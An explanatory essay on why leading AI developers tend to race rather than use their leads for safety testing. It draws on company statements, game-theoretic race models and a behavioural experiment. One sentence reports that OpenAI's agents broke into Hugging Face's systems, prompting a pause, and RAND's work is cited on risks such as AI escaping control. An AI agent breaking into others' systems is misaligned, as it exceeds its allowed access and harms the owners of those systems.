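# Why AI developers tend to spend leads on speed rather than caution

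## What a lead is, and what developers have said they would do with one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, through its DeepMind laboratory. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, and one of them is usually ahead of the rest. Its lead is the time a rival would need to match what it has now. A company with a six-month lead could spend five months checking its newest model for dangerous behaviour and still be first to market.

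Many people who worry about AI have hoped that leaders would spend a lead on caution, and some of the companies have encouraged that hope. Critics say leaders mostly go straight on to the next model or product. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Proposed explanations range from leaders misjudging their rivals to the demands of investors, and people disagree about how often leaders behave this way.

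### From training run to release

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text and other data well. In post-training, shorter rounds of training on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers teach the model to hold a conversation or write software. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test it for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), ways users could misuse it, and unintended behaviour. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, its published rules on which risks require which safeguards. It adds filters where the rules require them, then releases the model, often to a few partners first. In practice the stages overlap. Testers may begin on an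 unfinished version, and the next pretraining run may start before they finish testing the last model.

A developer can add or cut time at almost any point. It can delay pretraining. Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November 2026 to January, according to a passage by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reproduced in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A developer can also wait before using a finished model in its own research, which matters because current models write code for their successors. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait before doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Finally, a developer can run more or fewer tests, or delay the release.

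Delaying a release costs sales straight away but may leave the next model's training on schedule, whereas delaying a pretraining run slows development itself and costs little this quarter. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, drew the same distinction in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

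### Kinds of lead

That gap is the reason to separate a public lead, which compares released models, from an internal lead, which also counts models a developer has built and kept to itself. Anthropic's Mythos models are an example. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic first had them in February 2026 and opened them to general customers only in June. In between, a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. If "nearly" counts as matching, Anthropic's internal lead over that rival in that one skill lasted at most about eight months, counting from February, and its public lead at most about four, counting from June. Customers choosing between products saw the public lead, while Anthropic's own researchers had the benefit of the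 internal one.

OpenAI gave another example in September 2026. Axios reported that, within a week of releasing its flagship GPT-6 Astra, the company revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Rivals who compared themselves with Astra were therefore not comparing themselves with OpenAI's most powerful model.

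A developer can also lead in users. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, had tens of millions of users before Google or Anthropic offered a public chatbot. Such a lead can outlast a technical one, because people who have built habits and stored their work in one product do not switch each time a competitor's model scores a little higher.

A developer can gain a lead in computing capacity before it trains a model. Google entered the contest with its own data centres and AI chips it had designed itself, while OpenAI and Anthropic began by renting from cloud companies. More chips let a developer train sooner, run more experiments at once, or serve more customers. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things OpenAI does that look odd from outside, and attributes it to a belief in universal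 prosperity. A developer that buys capacity on that scale may gain a lead in future models, but it also has to pay for the capacity, which makes it harder to use the lead to wait.

### Ways to spend a lead

The usual account of caution comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield. In it, responsible development includes testing a system while it is being built, studying its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or drop it. A leader can therefore delay release, test for longer, or do both, though a delay without more testing does little except give the outside world time to prepare. It can also move researchers and computing capacity from making models more capable to making them safer, which leaves its current product unchanged but sets back the next one. Roger Dearnaley, commenting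 on StanislavKrym's post, reads Amodei's November essay as describing such a shift at Anthropic, with a significant number of researchers moving to safety work.

Helping a rival is the most unusual of the options, because it gives away part of the lead. A mild form is sharing safety findings. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the largest laboratories could count as a restriction of output under American competition law, so even a leader willing to help may hesitate.

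Spending a lead on speed means starting the next pretraining run at once, releasing early, turning the model into more products, or setting an unreleased model to work on research. Askell and colleagues explain that the company that goes first can keep its methods secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure hardware, data and talent before they become scarce. They also give the main objection, which is that late entrants can learn from the leader's research spending and mistakes. Some economists hold that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that were true of AI, leaders would have much less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing the more pessimistic case.

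### The argument that a lead buys safety

Careful work takes time, and a developer can take that time without losing its position only if its rivals are not close behind. Askell and colleagues support this second point in a footnote about races with no finishing line, where they write that the wider the gap between the front-runner and the second-place company, the weaker the front-runner's incentive to trade safety for speed. It follows that the world is safer if careful developers are well ahead.

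A weaker incentive still has some effect, though. A developer with a lead gives up less by being cautious, but it has to want to be cautious. A company that speeds up now to have more time later may also push its rivals to speed up, and then everyone reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a version of the argument for speeding up that she had heard from people worried about extinction. They said that safety research goes best on systems close to the dangerous ones, so the right plan is to get as near to those as possible and then stop, which works only if developers do stop.

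OpenAI set out its principles for pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI maintains that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worries that the last stretch of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So it promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

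The clause covers what OpenAI would do if another developer were ahead, not what it would do with a lead of its own. If the company in second place stops competing and starts helping, the leader can slow down without that rival overtaking it. The clause also leaves open who decides that a rival is safety-conscious, or that its chance of success is better than even, and a company in second place has obvious reasons to conclude that neither is true. OpenAI nonetheless presented the clause as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, lists the clause alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

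It is now unclear whether this promise still stands. The principles that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in April 2026 do not include it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter was still on the company's website in June with the clause intact. Altman now says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work", but he does not commit to this or name a trigger for it.

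Amodei calls Anthropic's version a race to the top. The company means to raise the standard for everyone by building carefully and succeeding commercially. Amodei told a critic in October 2026 that this works only for a company at the frontier. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), it "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". That passage appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

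He adds the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, so he supports limits on chip exports. The lead in this case belongs to a group of countries, and it allows their companies to slow down together. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sees a rivalry with China but concludes that no pause is possible, "because the Chinese won't pause". The two men disagree about how large a lead must be before anyone can safely use it to slow down.

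Some people doubt that it is good for any developer to have a long lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credit competition with preventing "a concentration of power". A developer far ahead of everyone else would come close to having that.

### What needs explaining, and what would count as evidence

AI developers' conduct is puzzling because it doesn't match their stated beliefs. On a Sunday in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". The same day, three days after Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a step towards AI that speeds up AI research.

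But the premise that leaders choose speed is contested. In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed a pretraining run, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An explanation has to allow for these cases, so it cannot claim that pressure from rivals makes caution impossible. Some leaders who appeared to choose speed may simply have had too little margin to spend, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

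The best evidence for any explanation would be a record of the decision made before anyone knew the outcome, such as minutes, internal messages or sworn testimony. Such a record can show that executives moved a date because of a particular rival, or that nobody involved mentioned rivals. Few of these records become public, and those that do may be public because somebody wanted them seen.

Timing is easier to observe. When a company releases a model two days after a competitor's announcement, the most it can have changed in response is the launch date, because a model takes months to build. Outsiders seldom know the original date, so they usually can't tell whether even that changed. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's training delay, saying that nobody outside the company saw the November start date or will see the day the run begins.

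Comparing a developer that faces a pressure with one that doesn't can help show whether the pressure matters. If investors' demands explain haste, for example, a lab funded by its parent company's profits should behave differently from one that must raise money every year. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in many other ways, so comparing one company before and after the pressure began is often more informative.

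Other industries supply more cases, though they are less comparable. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, nuclear energy and a strep A vaccine, for which American regulators banned human trials for decades. She guesses from these cases that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Her list shows that restraint is possible, but many of her examples involve law, stigma or agreements among scientists, and a company that is ahead and free to choose is in a different position. Her warning that people tend to treat any force greater than zero as irresistible applies better to AI developers, because a pressure on them may be real and still explain little.

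The reasons companies give in public deserve the least weight. A developer speaks to regulators, recruits, customers and shareholders at once, and "we are being careful" and "we must stay ahead" each please some of them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. Statements that carry legal risk if false deserve more weight. Anthropic mentioned its training delay in one such document, the prospectus for its share sale, a month before Amodei's essay, and even Tech Trenches accepts on that basis that the company delayed something. The prospectus is much weaker evidence of the motive than of the delay, since it presented the delay as a risk to investors, while the essay presented it as a higher standard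 of safety.

Critics of the leading laboratories have motives too. Aidan Gomez has argued that the laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help preserve their lead. He may be right, but he runs Cohere, which competes with them.

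## What models and an experiment predict a leader will do

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the idea that a lead lets a team be safer. It models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first, so taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that harms everybody, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

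Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse it finds a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

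### How a known lead turns into caution

Suppose every team in this model knows how capable the others are. The lead is the gap in capability between the first and second teams. Going from no precautions to complete ones would use up a lead of 1, so a lead of 0.2 would be enough to go a fifth of the way.

How much safety the leader can choose without being overtaken depends on how the second team would respond. Suppose the leader picks a safety level *s* and is ahead by *L*. The second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *L*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *L*, so overtaking is worth almost that much to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, in which case the second team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team does better by overtaking when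 *s* − *L* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety as far as *L*/*e* before the second team has any reason to reduce its own safety to overtake it. If *L*/*e* is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach this equilibrium by gradually reducing their precautions as the others do the same. Teams that began with complete safety would stop once the leader was down to *L*/*e*, because the second team would no longer gain by overtaking.

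With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.2 and a lead of 0.5 gives 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.4, because the second team then gains nothing by overtaking. If it stays behind, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make the win worth just under 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know each other's capabilities gives a higher risk of disaster when more teams compete, because the lead is likely to be narrower. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average lead is a third and the average risk is two thirds. With five teams, the average lead shrinks to a sixth and the risk rises to five sixths. Halving enmity in the two-team race lowers the risk to about 42%. These risks change if the teams don't know each other's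 capabilities.

In this model, a leader's only use for its lead is caution. At an enmity of 1, it spends exactly its lead on precautions. At a lower enmity it can spend more, because the second team also keeps some precautions. People hoped AI developers would behave this way, but critics say they do the opposite.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.05, the formula has the leader spend all of its lead on caution and still run a 95% risk of disaster, which an outsider would probably call reckless. So a leader's haste doesn't refute the model. A leader whose precautions didn't grow with its lead would be better evidence against it.

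Two of the model's assumptions make caution look like a small sacrifice. The first is that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so a leader has no other use for its spare capability. In practice, an AI developer may earn more the further ahead it gets. The second is that teams choose their level of safety once and the race ends when somebody wins, whereas releasing one AI model doesn't end the competition between developers.

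### When being further ahead pays

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop both assumptions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The risk continues during a pause because existing models are still above the threshold.

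Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows. A leader therefore earns more by extending its lead, unlike the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It has to weigh that gain against the chance of losing everything.

Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's, and the safety threshold rises at speed *g*. If two firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains extra capability at a rate of 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the danger of racing is lower than this, both firms earn more by racing. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − *g*)α by slowing down, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. At some levels of danger, therefore, both firms would do better by slowing down together, but neither will slow down alone.

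Fudenberg and Koh compare both numbers with what they call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value it actually has. They first consider equilibria in which firms respond only to the current situation, not to how it arose. If the effective hazard is below the lower number, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing isn't. If it is above the higher number, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria.

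In one example, safety advances at a speed of 0.5, a racing firm's capability advances at a speed of 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts level with safety at a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed to stay level with safety, while the follower races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both firms then stay level with safety, they are safe from there on. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has had a short safe period but lost its lead, and it ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the beginning.

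In either case, the follower races until it draws level, so the leader has to decide whether to slow down before the follower's behaviour shows whether it will stop. Even a follower that means to stop has a reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive waiting is to the leader. Pacing in this model also means giving up the lead altogether, so neither equilibrium would suit a developer that hoped to be careful and stay in front.

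A leader that has already passed the safety threshold may pause until safety or its rival catches up. In some cases it does better to race a little further before pausing. If safety is far behind, it races forever, since it would give up growth by waiting and still be exposed to disaster. So a leader that overshoots early may later find that stopping isn't worthwhile.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. The firms in the model care only about losing their own profits, and caring about harm to everyone else would also favour pacing. On this account, a leader may race because it thinks the danger is small, and the follower may have little influence on that choice. This explanation differs from pressure by rivals, though the two would look much the same from outside.

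The model's main limitation is that a firm can't speed up safety. The threshold rises at a rate no firm can change, so a leader can wait but can't move researchers from capabilities to alignment. In a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, waiting does let competitors learn more about the risky technology. Under that assumption, a leader would have more reason to spend its lead waiting.

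### More rivals, and a prize that is never safe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed and the danger rises.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, whereas in smaller markets a firm can expect to gain from it. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". On this view, a developer could believe its executives' warnings and still build as fast as it can.

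In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Whether it also raises the danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size, and with few competitors, extra resources can make development safer. This suggests that spare resources are more likely to go to safety in an industry with few firms than in a crowded one, but it doesn't show what a single leader would do with a surplus, because the result concerns the whole industry.

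In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the pressure to move fast. Gan models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing capacity to capability research. A larger share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three.

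When the labs race, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability is about 6%.

These outcomes differ for two reasons. First (the hazard externality), a lab's speed adds to a risk that falls on all three labs, but the lab counts only a third of it. Second, the labs compete for a prize, so a lab that arrives a month earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning. The three together gain nothing from this, since one of them wins anyway.

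Gan measures the pressure by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before a lab would accept it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25% a month, the rate at which the labs discount future money. A racing lab counts a third of the hazard, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5%, which is the sensitivity of the prize to a month's head start (0.075) multiplied by the number of rivals (two) and by the prize's share of the industry's total value (a half). The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

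| Case | Share of computing capacity for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common rule's share, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
| Contest remains, each lab counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, each lab counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for every lab | 0.06% | 6% |

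The share of racing attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is about 65%. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to any private gain from speed.

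In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves little, even when it cuts its research share almost to nothing. Two thirds of the industry's danger comes from the other two labs, which reduce their own shares only from 50% to 35%. The industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that the same rule would bring if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm, because competitors in their model slow down when the commitment is credible. Rivals in Gan's model also slow down when the first lab restrains itself heavily, but they hardly react to slight restraint, and under other assumptions about the prize they speed up.

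Gan's figures are for three labs that start level, but the formula for the prize also gives a rough idea of a leader's incentive to go faster. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, up from one in three. Gan doesn't make the next calculation, but by the same formula one more month of lead would raise the value of that lab's stake by about 2.1%, compared with 2.5% for a lab level with its rivals. A year's lead therefore reduces the reward for speed only slightly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide enough lead guarantees the win, so the leader can be careful without risking the prize. In Gan's model, no lead makes winning certain, and every extra month improves the leader's odds.

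Gan's model also suggests that much of the incentive to rush comes from the possibility of gaining a lead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a single shared risk. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come late and labs keep some research private. The findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

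### How far Gan's numbers can be trusted

Gan calls the inputs illustrative, but the results depend heavily on them. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing capacity into research, then sets the strength of the contest to match. A finding that the contest matters more than the other forces is therefore largely built in, and Gan acknowledges that the one-half target largely determines the contest's share of the pressure.

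If labs race that fast, and if a month's delay would cut the danger by as much as the model implies, then impatience and the hazard externality are far too weak to explain the speed. The contest could explain it, or the labs may not believe the risk is as high as 75%. At a 25% risk, the contest's share of the gap, averaged over the two orders, falls to 44%. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, however strong the contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though these aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed, which ought to be higher.

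In Gan's model, the assumed research share stops being an equilibrium if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Gan also fixes each lab's research share for the whole period, so a lab can't slow down when it learns it is ahead or speed up when it learns it is behind. That is a serious omission for predicting what a leader will do, and Gan lists observable leads among the things that could change the results.

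Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race in the model, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much as before by raising it. A voluntary pledge to limit speed wouldn't hold, because every lab would gain by breaking it.

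The audits might still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. Gan tests this by raising every lab's safety share from 5% of its computing capacity to 25%. The labs respond by putting all the rest into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates the labs' response, because they earn nothing from serving customers and lose nothing by stopping, whereas real developers need revenue. The model also leaves out how well auditors would do their job, including whether they would catch a dangerous system before release.

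### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who argue about AI races often use one of two textbook games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and prefers to race if it doesn't. A leader who wants to slow down needs some way to bind its rivals if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but only a good reason to expect them to follow if it is a stag hunt.

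Newcomers to the argument that superintelligence might end humanity tend to ask why anyone is still building it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, opens with students asking this question and rejects the ready answer that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Formal models differ on what kind of game an AI race is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is a prisoner's dilemma when two teams are level and enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5. Either could cut its safety slightly, win for certain and expect nearly 1. If both keep cutting, they end up with no safety and expect 0. A lead weakens the dilemma because the second team eventually gives up.

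The labs in Gan's model are also in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off under the common rule, but each would gain by leaving it. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it, but these labs choose only once and can't respond to one another's choices.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do that, and the game they play depends on the level of danger. In the middle range, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, it is a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but each would race if it expected the other to. They can keep pacing if each plans to race forever once the other races. At low danger, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, which game theorists call deadlock, and racing harms only the people whose interests the firms don't count. At high danger, a firm would slow down even if its rival never did.

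The stag hunt can also turn back into a prisoner's dilemma if a firm can race in secret for long enough, because retaliation would then come too late to deter it. Which game applies therefore depends on how dangerous racing is and how soon a developer would find out that a rival had started racing, and people in the industry dispute both.

RAND, an American research organisation, modelled races between countries in which each state weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against perceived risks, such as an AI escaping control. Its analysts conclude that incentives will probably keep favouring acceleration. That fits both a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, so it doesn't show which of the two games countries are playing.

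The public statements of AI executives don't show whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, several executives backed a slower pace so long as others slowed too. A player in either game would say that, because both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A better test would be for one developer to slow down first and see how the others respond, but few have tried it.

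### What people did in a race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a race. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paired them as rival companies competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

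In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player who had moved further then won 100 points, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds.

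At the end of the race, only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people in the 90% group to play Safe more often than people in the 60% group, but both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of decisions after the first round. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

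They added the 10% group later, after participants had behaved differently from what their model implied. Unsafe play was more common in that group, at 64%. But the groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 67 of the 97 people in the 10% group and 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. When the analysis accounted for nationality and the course of the game, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

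Fernández Domingos and Han found their more interesting results in exploratory analyses, after their main predictions had failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. The effect of position in the race was more complicated. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This is roughly what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, since a player who is ahead can be careful with less risk of losing the lead. A player one step ahead who switches to Safe keeps the lead for at least another round, because an Unsafe rival gains only half a step per round.

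The pattern reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. In the regression, when both players had just played Safe, each step of lead changes a player's tendency to play Unsafe by −0.296 on the logarithmic scale that such models use. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the effect rises by 0.466 to +0.170. So when the rival had played Safe, a player who had just chosen Unsafe was slightly more likely to do it again the further ahead it was. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise their findings by saying that being ahead reduces Unsafe play, but this is true only of players who had just played Safe. When they left out the interactions between position and previous choices, being ahead was weakly associated with more Unsafe play.

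The rules of the game help to explain this. Every player moves at least one step a round, and only Unsafe moves add an extra half step, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than its rival. A one-step lead takes exactly two more Unsafe moves. Leaders are therefore mostly people who were already inclined to play Unsafe. They may have just carried on, or success may have encouraged them. The analysis partly accounts for inclination by including each player's first move, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect. Leading AI developers may also have got ahead partly because they were willing to move fast. If so, their haste once ahead would reflect who becomes a leader as much as the effect of having a lead.

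Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population of players who imitate whatever strategies pay best. With strong imitation, always playing Unsafe does well when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. At 90%, it starts with Safe and then copies the rival in the same way. The version of the simulation that best fits the participants includes much more random behaviour, so these strategies describe at most tendencies in the data.

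The evidence on leaders is thin. The result for players who were ahead after Safe play is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the first move. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, the effect of position and its reversal both have the same direction as before, but neither is significant. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

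The stakes in the experiment were small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. The game also had no counterpart to the boards, investors and regulators that executives answer to when deciding when to release a model. An Unsafe winner risked only its own earnings, not the other player's, so the experiment has no hazard externality and gave participants no reason to hold back for fear of harming others.

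## Misjudging how far along rivals are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows the size of its lead can choose a level of safety equal to that lead divided by its enmity. An AI developer doesn't know the size of its lead, because a rival's released models show only the least that the rival can do, and the rival keeps its newer work secret. One explanation for leaders' haste is that they have to guess how far along rivals are, and they guess too high.

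### How a wrong guess shortens the testing

A developer might finish a model and have the option of testing it for three more months, while its nearest rival is eight months behind. The developer's executives know what their own unreleased models can do, but they have to guess at the rival's from rumours, news of staff changing jobs, reports of chip purchases and the rival's last release. They plan for the worst plausible case, which they decide is a three-month lead. Three more months of testing would then seem to use up the whole lead, so they test for only one month.

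The lead-over-enmity formula shows how much such a mistake can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 1 and the true lead is 0.4. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. A leader that thinks its lead is 0.2 chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. Whatever the enmity, believing that the lead is half its true size halves the level of safety, although safety falls by less if the true lead was more than enough for complete safety. The leader gains nothing from the extra risk, because with a safety level of 0.4 it would still have stayed ahead of a rival that took no precautions.

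Overestimating the lead can be as dangerous. If the same leader believes it is 0.6 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. A second team that knows the true gap can then overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which again means a risk of about 80%. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse mistaken beliefs, but these figures follow from the rules of their model.

Developers who tend to think rivals are closer than they are will usually be too hasty. Those who are uncertain about rivals but guess right on average will be too hasty on some occasions and too relaxed on others. We should therefore expect leaders in general to move faster than they would if they knew the truth only if their guesses are biased.

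It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer has misjudged a rival's progress or is uncertain about it and planning for the worst case. An uncertain developer's best guess may be that the rival is eight months behind, but if its executives think losing the lead would be far worse than skipping some tests, they may act as though the gap were three months, even though they haven't misjudged it. Learning the true gap would still change what they did, so secrecy is part of the cause, along with how much they mind losing.

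Developers can overestimate their rivals, because rivals like to boast and a rumour of a breakthrough probably spreads further than a rumour of a delay. But a developer that compares its own unreleased model with a rival's released one will think it is further ahead than it is.

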